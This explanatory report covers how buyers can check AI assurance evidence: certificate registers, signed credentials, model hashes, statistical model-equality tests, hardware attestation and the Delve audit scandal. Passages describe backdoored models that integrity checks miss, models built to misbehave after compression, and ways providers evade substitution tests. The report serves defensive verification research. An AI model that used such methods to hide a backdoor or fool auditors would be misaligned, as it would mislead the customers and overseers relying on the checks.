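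A certificate from late 2026 can be genuine even if it carries the mark of IAF, which no longer exists. Global ACI has designed a new mark for certificates, but in April 2026 it paused the launch while it registers the trademark, according to *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. In the meantime, Global ACI holds a licence for IAF's mark. Until the launch, the new mark on a certificate would be a reason to ask questions.

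### What an outsider can confirm about three developers

The bank can look up the current status of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in Schellman's directory. Anthropic's STAR entry is less helpful because, on 1 December 2026, it still lacked a certificate number and the issuer's name.

The Cloud Security Alliance has also changed the label on that entry, from "STAR Level 2, Third-Party Audit" in March 2026 to "Partner Entries" by December. The date stayed the same, so the certificate itself probably did not change. But a bank that had noted "STAR Level 2" in its supplier file would no longer find that level on the entry.

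It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA counts the company among those that advertise one. Efros' *OpenAI ChatGPT*, an unofficial supplier profile, recorded none as of May 2026, while StackPosture, a similar site, marked one as "Verified" on 10 June. Both could be right if OpenAI obtained the certificate between those dates. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, covers SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 for its business products but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* did not mention the standard on 16 November. A buyer who needs the certificate can ask OpenAI for its number and the issuer's name, then search the issuer's directory.

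OpenAI's security audits are easier to confirm. Its portal publishes the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and lists the latest SOC 2 Type 2 report as covering 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Only authenticated users can read the report, but anyone can see that it covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It does not cover processing integrity, so the bank knows before signing anything not to expect evidence about the accuracy of a model's output.

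According to a notice on the portal, the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but the July table shows six products, including Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare, with a tick for all three audits. The notice is undated and may be older, but a hospital should look for its product's name on the certificate itself.

A register can show visitors that evidence is old even if they don't know the rules on validity. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) contains a self-assessment from 24 June 2025. It carried no warning in early June 2026, but by 27 August the alliance had marked it "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated it within its validity period. The alliance says this does not necessarily mean non-compliance.

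Microsoft names Mastermind as the issuer of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and lists the products covered, Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot. Customers of other Microsoft AI products can therefore tell that they need to ask for different evidence. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* names Schellman and ANAB but refers readers to the certificate for the list of services.

### Trust centres

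A trust centre is a website where a company collects its certificates, audit reports and security policies for customers. Buyers do not have to request each document by email, and it helps them when a company publishes its statement of applicability or a full certificate there. But the company decides what appears and when to take it down. If Schellman suspended a client's certificate, the PDF on the client's trust centre would not change unless the client replaced it.

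Honest companies also leave old material online. OpenAI's portal has two notices that each call a SOC 2 report its "most recent", one for a period ending in June 2025 and the other in June 2026. A buyer who found only the first would think that OpenAI's assurance had lapsed. The trust centre is a good place to get a copy of a document, which is best checked in the issuer's directory.

### How verification addresses fail

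The QR code on a certificate may open a page on the holder's own website. Any green tick the bank sees there comes from Calder Models, so it is no better evidence than the PDF. Calder Models may host the page only for convenience, but the bank still has to check the certificate with Northmere.

A lookalike issuer is more dangerous. A fraudster could register a web address one letter away from Northmere's, copy the logo and build a search box that confirms every number on the fake certificates. The first step of the check protects against this, because the accreditation body's list leads to the real Northmere. The fraudster might also invent an accreditation body, so a buyer who doesn't recognise the name should look for it among the bodies that Global ACI recognises. IAF CertSearch gives counterfeiting as one reason it exists. It also mentions the simpler tricks of continuing to claim an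 expired certificate and passing off an unaccredited certificate as accredited.

Some genuine verification addresses show too little to confirm who holds the certificate. CodeGRC's *Sample Attestation*, from a small firm that reviews software security, explains that the public check shows only the certificate's status, its dates and a fingerprint (a short code that identifies a document or file), not the project's name or the findings. This protects the client, but someone else could present the same certificate number as their own and the check would still return "valid". To catch this, the buyer would need the full attestation from the client and a way to match it to the fingerprint. A register can show the holder's name and still keep the findings confidential.

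A published scope can be too vague to use. BSI's entry for FTI Technology lists the certified activities as "Controlling Location, Data Center Operation, Security Operations, and Media Handling and Media Storage". Someone who buys a particular FTI product cannot tell from this whether the certificate covers it. When the bank checks an AI developer's certificate, it should ask the certifier, not the salesman, whether the scope includes the service named in the bank's contract, and keep the written answer.

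If the link is dead, the certificate's status is unknown. The certifier may have redesigned its website, merged or gone out of business. IAF's site is now an archive, so old documents that refer readers to IAF for current information lead to a notice about its closure. The bank should contact the certifier another way, and then the accreditation body if the certifier does not answer. Until one of them confirms the certificate, the bank should treat it as missing.

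Reports shared under a confidentiality agreement have no public entry to compare them with. A buyer who receives a SOC 2 report can find the audit firm's contact details independently and ask whether it issued a report to that supplier for that period. The firm may need the supplier's permission to reply, and a refusal is a reason to worry. Asking the firm would expose a fabricated report, but it would not show how carefully the auditors worked.

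### Signed digital certificates

A digital signature would solve some of these problems. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the certificate's text. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, has published a format for signed documents called Verifiable Credentials. The table shows how the main fields might look for the Calder 3 certificate, with an invented start date.

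| Field | Entry for Calder 3 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `issuer` | Northmere Certification Ltd | Identifies whose public key the bank needs |
| `credentialSubject` | Calder 3, release 3.1, with the findings | Ties the certificate to one model |
| `validFrom` | 6 July 2026 | The bank's software rejects the certificate before this date |
| `validUntil` | 31 December 2026 | The software rejects it after this date |
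| `credentialStatus` | A link to Northmere's status list and a position on it | Lets the software find out whether Northmere has suspended or revoked the certificate |
| `proof` | Northmere's signature | Exposes any alteration |

The status list is a long row of ones and zeros, with a position for each certificate. On a revocation list, a zero means the issuer has not revoked the certificate, and a one means it has. A separate list can record suspensions, which the issuer may later lift. W3C's standard for these lists requires at least 131,072 positions. The bank downloads the whole list, so Northmere cannot tell which certificate the bank is checking.

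When Calder 3 gains its web browser on 10 August, Northmere changes one digit in the list. The next time the bank's software downloads the list, the software reports that the certificate no longer holds. The bank doesn't have to visit a website or notice the change itself. The certificate would expire on its end date without any action by Northmere, but its status changes only if Northmere learns about the browser.

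The signature remains correct after a revocation, so software that checks the signature but skips the status list will accept a revoked certificate. If the list is offline, the bank has the same problem as with a dead link, and it has to decide beforehand whether its software should accept or refuse certificates in that case.

A signature does not prove that the signer is a real certifier. Anyone can create a key and sign a certificate under Northmere's name, so the bank has to get the public key from a source it already trusts, ideally the accreditation body. Someone who stole Northmere's secret key could also sign convincing certificates until Northmere replaced it. A signature also does not prove that Northmere tested the model well, that the company presenting the certificate is the one it names, or that the model in use is the one Northmere tested.

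Signed credentials would help large buyers most, since their software could check thousands of suppliers every night. IAF's rules give certifiers little reason to issue them, because a link to a digital certificate is an optional field in CertSearch. Certifiers would need some other reason to adopt them, perhaps demand from large customers.

### A public tracker of audits

Buyers can use CertSearch and the certifiers' directories to check a certificate they already know of. CertSearch deliberately prevents users from listing everything a certifier has issued, and companies join STAR voluntarily. Nobody can use these registers to find out which AI developers have had no outside audit, or whose audit was the most thorough.

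Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of the quantity and quality of audits and auditors, and that the results be public. A live tracker could publish them, listing each developer's auditor and the audit's date, scope, assurance level and the conditions on which its findings depend. If one of those conditions failed, the tracker could show this to everyone at once. It could also show where information is missing, which a developer's own trust centre is unlikely to do.

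The two unofficial profiles that disagreed about OpenAI are small trackers of this kind, and they show how much a tracker's reliability depends on who maintains it. A reader cannot tell whether one profile was wrong or the facts changed between May and June. A better tracker would link each entry to the issuer's own record, date every check and publish its corrections. It would also need funders who accept unfavorable findings. AI companies are among the proposed funders, but they could press for gentle descriptions of their own audits. Insurers would want to know about weak audits before setting their prices.

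A tracker could collect the redacted audit reports that Illinois will soon require developers to publish. The six signatories of the White House accord could supply the first entries by naming their external auditors.

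## Proving that the model in use is the model that was tested

A register can confirm that a certificate is genuine and current, but not that the service a customer uses runs the model the issuer tested. The bank uses Calder 3 only by sending text to a web address and getting text back. Calder Models could replace the weights, rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter or change the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the address and product name would stay the same.

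Sometimes the company itself doesn't know whether the model in use is the one that was tested. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes two cases from 2025. xAI's Grok ran on X with altered instructions on three occasions, because of rogue employees or a faulty update. Bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

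### Why a product name is not enough

The provider decides which model a product name refers to. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Dated version names are more precise, but the provider assigns those too, and Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 changed even though the dated name did not.

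A full identifier would have to cover everything that shapes the answers:

| Part of the service | What the identifier would record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A code computed from the weight files | A new or further-trained model runs under the old name |
| Compression | The method, and a code for the compressed files | The provider stores the weights less precisely to save money, and answers get worse |
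| Tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and configuration | Codes for these files | The right weights run with the wrong settings |
| Serving software and chips | A code for the software, and the type of chip | A bug or a different chip changes the output |
| Standing instructions, filters and tools | The exact text, versions and permissions | The same weights refuse less or can do more |
| Sampling settings | For example the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is | The same model gives more erratic answers |

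### Hashes and signatures for downloadable models

The codes in the table are *cryptographic hashes*, which a program computes from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so two files with matching hashes can be treated as identical.

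A hash is useful only if the customer gets the correct value from someone trustworthy, so publishers sign it, as issuers sign digital certificates. For a model that anyone can download, the check has four steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists them in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key.
3. The bank downloads the files, the manifest and the signature, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
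4. The bank computes the hashes itself and compares them with the manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a tool for signing models. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use a service called Sigstore. When a signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for only minutes, then records the signature in a public log. Publishers who use Sigstore have no long-lived key for a thief to steal, and anyone can search the log for signatures the publisher did not make.

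A match proves that the bank has the same files that this signer published. It does not show that the model is safe, because a publisher can sign a dangerous model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) notes that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. If the model had a backdoor when it was signed, the files would still match.

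The match also stops being useful once someone modifies the files. If the bank compresses the model to fit its own machines, the hash changes, and the original finding may no longer hold. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers built models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved after compression, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent. Further training can also change how a model handles unrelated tasks. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples of computer code and, after a single pass through the data, could often detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

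A changed hash does not show how much a model's behaviour has changed, because altering one number among billions gives a completely different hash, just as replacing the whole model does.

### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

A customer who reaches a model over a network cannot hash its files. If the weights are public, though, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. Models choose words partly at random, so single answers seldom match and the comparison has to be statistical.

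Gao and colleagues designed the best-known test of this kind. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked both the trusted copy and the service to continue each passage ten times, with up to 50 tokens each time. To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They averaged this count separately over pairs from the trusted copy (*a*), pairs from the service (*b*), and mixed pairs (*c*). The distance between the two sources is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

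Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero. The researchers then drew both samples from the trusted copy many times to see how large the distance gets by chance alone.

In simulations, the test detected compression or hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it caught the typical alteration about three times in four. It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in precision. In the summer of 2024 the researchers ran it on 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's failed, and one of them was about as far from the real Llama-3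 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A failure did not prove cheating, since a faulty setting could also cause one. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

### What later tests found

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest provider could easily defeat this test by mixing answers from a compressed Llama model with answers from the original. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself did not help either, because it seldom gave its size or precision correctly, and a system prompt could make it give another name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

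Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them, which makes it harder to detect a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of older tests high enough to let all such legitimate variations pass. With 200 requests, those tests then had no power to detect a provider that swapped one answer in ten.

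One method runs the claimed model locally and scores how unlikely each answer is under that model. It adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch, which cancels most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected a different model answering one request in ten at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time.

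Repeating such a test makes it more likely to catch a swap, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. Two independent audits, each with 69 per cent power, would catch the swap 90 per cent of the time. But monthly audits of the honest service with the worst false-alarm rate would have about a 58 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Most honest services in the experiment had far lower rates.

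The method caught the swap at most 7 per cent of the time on long answers when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. A certificate needs to detect this kind of change, since a new release often resembles the last. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude or GPT.

A company that buys access to a certified model through an unofficial reseller has more reason to worry that it is getting a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's involvement, and found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of them. They tested 24 endpoints (the addresses that answer requests), and 11 failed a check of the model's characteristic style. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered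 about 37 per cent of medical questions correctly, against 84 per cent for the official service. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes one check may not stay consistent afterwards.

### Watching for change without the weights

It is easier to detect whether a service has changed since an earlier date. This also works for closed models, because the service's earlier answers serve as the reference.

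Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, which some providers return on request. Because these probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, they compared averages over adjacent periods of 24 requests. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. This is about one change per endpoint every 14 months, although OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The changes could not be confirmed because the only two providers that replied, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details.

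Only about a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore looked for prompts where the two most likely next words are almost exactly tied, since even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The method needs only ordinary text output, and hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found that 8 changed, including the Mistral endpoint that Together AI had redirected.

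Northmere could record such answers on the last day of testing and publish them with the certificate. If the answers later changed suddenly, Northmere would know when to investigate, though not whether the change was material. A provider trying to hide a change could use the old model to answer the published prompts, so Northmere would do better to keep some prompts secret.

### Hardware attestation

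Output tests infer the model from its answers. Hardware attestation provides more direct evidence, because a chip reports what software it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what is inside. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips do this together. In outline:

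1. The protected area starts, and the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. That software computes a hash of the model's weights before running them, and adds it to the report.
3. The chip signs the report with a secret key that nobody can extract. The maker's own signature vouches for the key.
4. The customer's software checks the signatures back to the maker and compares both hashes with the expected values.
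5. If they match, the customer sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

The weights can stay secret, because the customer needs only their hash. But the serving software must be open to inspection, because it could otherwise report a false hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this arrangement for a proprietary model. Outsiders can check the server's source code, and a certificate links the reported hash to a benchmark score. In a working deployment described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a program checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration at start-up against hashes fixed in the attested software, and does not load the model if they differ.

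The protection now slows models only slightly when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on Nvidia's B200 chips with such software, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not test whether the protection withstands attack. Cai and colleagues independently found a loss of under 3 per cent on an older H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, although the first word took 9 to 16 per cent longer to arrive.

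Customers who rely on attestation transfer their trust from the provider to the chip maker. Researchers have broken several earlier protected environments, for example by interfering with a server's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between H100s. The next generation of the chip was designed to fix both weaknesses. The attestation report would also not cover a filter that runs on a separate, unprotected server.

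### A safety test inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technology to run the test itself. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions to a protected area, which runs the test and signs a record linking the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the score. This prevents the developer from training on the questions and the auditor from copying the weights. When a customer later uses the model in another protected area, the software compares the model's hash with the one in the signed record and aborts if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed link to the audit score.

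The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no AI chips at the time. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The table compares the prototype with a less compressed version of the same model running on an ordinary AI chip.

| Measure | Protected prototype | Ordinary AI chip |
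|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Speed, tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The protected run therefore cost about 48 times as much. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's text matches the run on ordinary processors without protection. At the prototype's speed, a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to about five times, and the newer measurements of such chips suggest it could be much lower.

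Compression creates a limit that is harder to fix. The protocol lets a developer test a compressed model, prove that it came from the full one, and sell the full one. But the two models' scores on knowledge questions differ by 7.5 percentage points in the table, which the researchers attribute to precision and a shorter context. A safety score for the compressed model would therefore be imperfect evidence about the full one.

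### Proposals for tying evidence to a model

Tan and colleagues propose a *promotion gate*, a checkpoint that a model file has to pass before a company trains it further or deploys it. The publisher signs claims about the file, such as its training data, the results of security scans and the permissions it needs. The claims are bound to the file's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file of the same name. The gate checks the signatures, scans the file, and allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing. Their position paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no results.

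Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any compression, the deployment and finally each answer. Every record contains the hash of the one before it. For very large models, software would hash each layer separately and then combine the hashes into one. The draft's example records have fields for weights, compression and hardware but none for standing instructions or filters, so they would not have exposed the altered instructions in Grok.

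A signature on an answer proves only that the provider claimed a particular model produced it. This helps in a dispute, because the provider cannot later deny the claim, but a dishonest provider can sign a false one. The hardware report in the deployment record could expose the lie. *AEX* (2026) proposes similar signed records of requests and answers that providers could add to existing services.

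Another approach uses mathematical proofs instead of special hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that such proofs take several minutes even for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow to prove every answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) therefore has the provider publish a hash commitment to its model and prove only a random sample of answers. An auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands proofs for the answers it has received.

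| Approach | State in December 2026 | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | Running code | The model's publisher |
| Output comparison and change tracking | Published code that researchers have run on commercial services | Nobody's, though some methods need public weights or token probabilities |
| Attestation by Intel and Nvidia chips | Commercial technology | The provider and the hosting company |
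| Attestable Audits | Prototype with one small model | The developer, the auditor and the hosting company |
| IMMACULATE | Research framework | The provider |
| AEX | Protocol design | The provider |
| Promotion gate | Position paper | Publishers, who have to sign their claims |
| Sharif's chain of records | An individual's draft, due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed | The developer and the provider |

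### One update, several checks

Suppose Northmere adds three things to the specimen certificate: a hash of the weights of Calder 3.1, a hash of the serving software with its instructions and filter settings, and a sample of answers recorded on 26 June. Calder Models runs the service on chips that support attestation, and the bank's software checks the chips' attestation report each time it connects. On 20 July Calder Models replaces release 3.1 with 3.2, which has had further training, and still sells it as Calder 3.

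After the update, the product name still matches, and the register still lists the certificate as valid until somebody tells Northmere. If the bank could examine the new files, it would find a valid signature, because Calder Models signed them. Only the comparison with the hash on the certificate shows the bank that the certificate does not cover release 3.2, and it does so on the first connection.

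Other changes would show up differently:

| What Calder Models does | Hash of the weights | Hash of the serving software | Comparison with the June answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 3.1 with 3.2 | Differs | May match | Probably differs, but close relatives are hard to tell apart |
| Compresses 3.1 to save money | Differs | May match | Often too small a difference to detect |
| Loosens a filter | Matches | Differs, if the filter runs inside the protected area | Differs only if the sample contains requests that the filter used to block |
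| Updates its servers without changing the model | Matches | Differs | May raise a false alarm |
| Sends one request in ten to a cheaper model on an ordinary server | Matches on nine connections in ten; the tenth has no valid report | The same | May miss it |

The bank would need Northmere's help with routine server updates. Northmere could review each one and publish the new hash if nothing relevant had changed.

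The scheme also has to begin during testing. Northmere sent its 4,000 requests through the public interface, so it had to trust Calder Models about which files produced the answers. If Northmere had sent the requests to an attested server and kept the signed reports, it could show that the hash on the certificate belonged to the model it tested.

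## Whether the auditor can be trusted

Even if Northmere's register lists the certificate for Calder 3 as valid and the hash on it matches the model in use, the bank doesn't know whether Northmere's staff did the tests carefully, or at all. A 2026 dispute over the compliance company Delve was about the same question.

### The Delve case

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for getting through security audits such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and it was soon valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve promised to make companies compliant in days. Its customers included AI companies such as Lovable, which makes a coding tool.

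In late December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email claiming that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. People at several of these companies compared notes, and in March 2026 one of them published the results in *Delve*, under a pseudonym (DeepDelver, 2026). The article alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without checking anything. In a SOC 2 examination, the client describes its own system, but the auditor must design the tests and reach the conclusion.

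The group had 575 files from the spreadsheet, of which 81 were ISO/IEC 27001 forms and 494 were draft SOC 2 reports. They searched the drafts for stock sentences and found one about scanning devices in 493 of the 494, and another, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. The widely repeated figure "493 of 494" counts the drafts that share the sentence about scanning devices, but WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* uses it to mean that the reports were near-identical.

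The auditors' own part of the reports provides stronger evidence than shared wording in descriptions of security measures. Many small software companies have similar measures, so similar descriptions prove little. All 259 Type 2 drafts listed the same four controls as untestable because no relevant event had occurred. According to the drafts, no client had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control was about holding cyber insurance, but the conclusion beside it was about the absence of incidents. The conclusion about security incidents was missing the same word in every draft.

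A bank that read only one of these reports would have no reason to doubt its statement. But if each company had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customer during its audit period, which DeepDelver puts at three months, the chance that all 259 companies lost nobody would be 0.95^259, or about one in 590,000.

Some drafts had blanks where the client was supposed to describe itself, yet already contained the tests, the results and a favourable opinion. Others seemed to come from trial runs of a program, with "sdf" as the company's name. One had the name of the audit firm Accorian on its cover and the licence number of another firm, Accorp, beneath the opinion.

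All of this concerns drafts, so the case depends heavily on whether anyone changed them before signing. DeepDelver compared the draft for the company Ziina with its published report and found that the only difference was a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same was true of the other companies but gives few examples.

DeepDelver is anonymous and was an unhappy customer. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet about it while trying to win business. But the group published the files, so anyone can repeat the searches without trusting DeepDelver.

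### Delve's answer and what is known since

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March, denied the main accusation. Delve said it was an automation platform that gives auditors access to evidence and gives customers a draft to edit. It said licensed auditors then tested the controls independently and issued the final reports, and that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network. Delve expected reports to overlap because its customers adopt a fixed set of controls, and said its templates came from the auditors. It described the ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points that customers were responsible for correcting.

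Delve then offered customers free new audits by a peer-reviewed firm and direct contact with their auditors. In early April, Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched audits. Delve's founders also alleged that an attacker had bought its service under false pretences, copied its internal data and used the data in a smear campaign.

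If the attack happened, it would explain how the files got out, but it would not make them false. Kaushik calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so both sides agree on where it came from.

| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's account | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the leaked files genuine? | Yes | It was Delve's spreadsheet, and an attacker took it | Agreed in the main |
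| Did the drafts share standard text? | Yes, almost all of them | Yes, as is normal with templates | Agreed, though Delve disputes what it means |
| Did the auditors' conclusions come before the evidence? | Yes, even in drafts with blanks | The drafts were only a starting point | Disputed, but anyone can inspect the drafts |
| Did auditors test the controls before signing? | No | Yes, independently | Disputed, with no published official finding |
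| Did Delve fabricate evidence? | Yes, including board minutes and staff checks | No, it supplied templates | Disputed, with no published official finding |

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has confirmed only that it is looking into the matter. In a notice on its website in June, it referred to anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and promised action if its members had broken professional standards, worked without a licence or failed to enrol in peer review. WeMoral reports a class action, which remains unconfirmed. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026).

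Businesses began cutting ties with Delve without waiting for a finding. Hills reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, asked it to leave, and that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust. Inc. reported that Lovable and two other customers were moving to rival platforms. These decisions show that people who knew the company found the allegations believable, but they aren't evidence that the auditors did no testing.

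The possible harm extends beyond Delve's customers. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes a public company that reportedly cited a Delve report in its filings with the securities regulator. Anyone who relied on those filings would have depended on an auditor they had never heard of.

### Which checks would have caught it

If the allegations are true, most of the checks in the previous two sections would have found nothing wrong, because the signatures were real and the audit firms would have confirmed that the reports were theirs.

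For ISO/IEC 27001, a buyer could at least have asked whether an accreditation body had approved the certifier for that standard. According to Inc., the allegations include certificates from unaccredited overseas firms, but Delve says its auditors were accredited. Checking an accreditation body's list could have settled the question in minutes.

A careful reader might also have caught some faults from a single SOC 2 report. The conclusion about insurance made no sense. DeepDelver describes another report, for the data centre company Duos Edge, that listed all five categories of the SOC 2 criteria as covered, although its tests covered only security. A buyer would have seen the gap by comparing the list at the front with the tests at the back.

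Comparing reports would have been far more effective. A bank with 300 suppliers probably has several reports from the same audit firm, and two of them side by side would have shown the same tests, results and missing word. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make a reader curious. But SOC 2 reports are confidential, to protect companies' defences from attackers, so most readers never see more than one report from a firm and can't spot a careless auditor this way.

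Buyers can also ask for the evidence behind a claim, even if they don't suspect fraud. DeepDelver's company had a report, and some large customers accepted it without reading it. Others asked for the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems. The company had never had one done, though it should have, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

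IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises customers to get written confirmation that the auditors ran their own tests. A dishonest auditor could sign a false confirmation, but that would make a later lawsuit easier.

The low price was a warning sign that only Delve's clients could see. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve's price for SOC 2 down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for specialist testers at only $30 an hour.

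### The client chooses and pays

Delve is an extreme case of an ordinary arrangement. The company being assessed chooses the assessor, agrees the fee and can hire someone else next year, and the readers who depend on the result have no say. Calder Models, as the customer, wants a favourable opinion soon and at a low price, while the bank wants a correct one.

This can affect the work of honest auditors too. Suppose two firms quote Calder Models for the same audit, and one plans to check 25 changes to the live model while the other plans to check 100. Both can produce a report with the same wording on the cover. If buyers never read past the cover, Calder Models gains nothing by paying more for the firm that checks 100.

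Auditors' concern for their reputation should keep them honest, and often does. A large firm has more to lose from a scandal than it can earn from any one client. But this only works if people notice bad work, and the flaws a security audit misses may never come to light, because most badly protected companies are not breached in any given year.

Auditors can also depend on the compliance platforms that send them clients. DeepDelver estimated that more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients in the preceding six months had gone through Accorp or another firm, Gradient. An auditor in that position can withstand losing any single client but not the platform that sends them all. Delve says its customers were free to choose another firm, and some did.

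### The credit-rating precedent

The usual comparison is to credit rating agencies, and Zeltser made it when he criticized AIUC's combined roles. These agencies give opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, American investors paid for ratings. The agencies then began to charge the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rated.

In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them, partly because many investors could hold only highly rated assets. A bank could show a planned security to several rating agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. A few banks also supplied much of the agencies' business, so an agency that lost one of them lost a lot of income.

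The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

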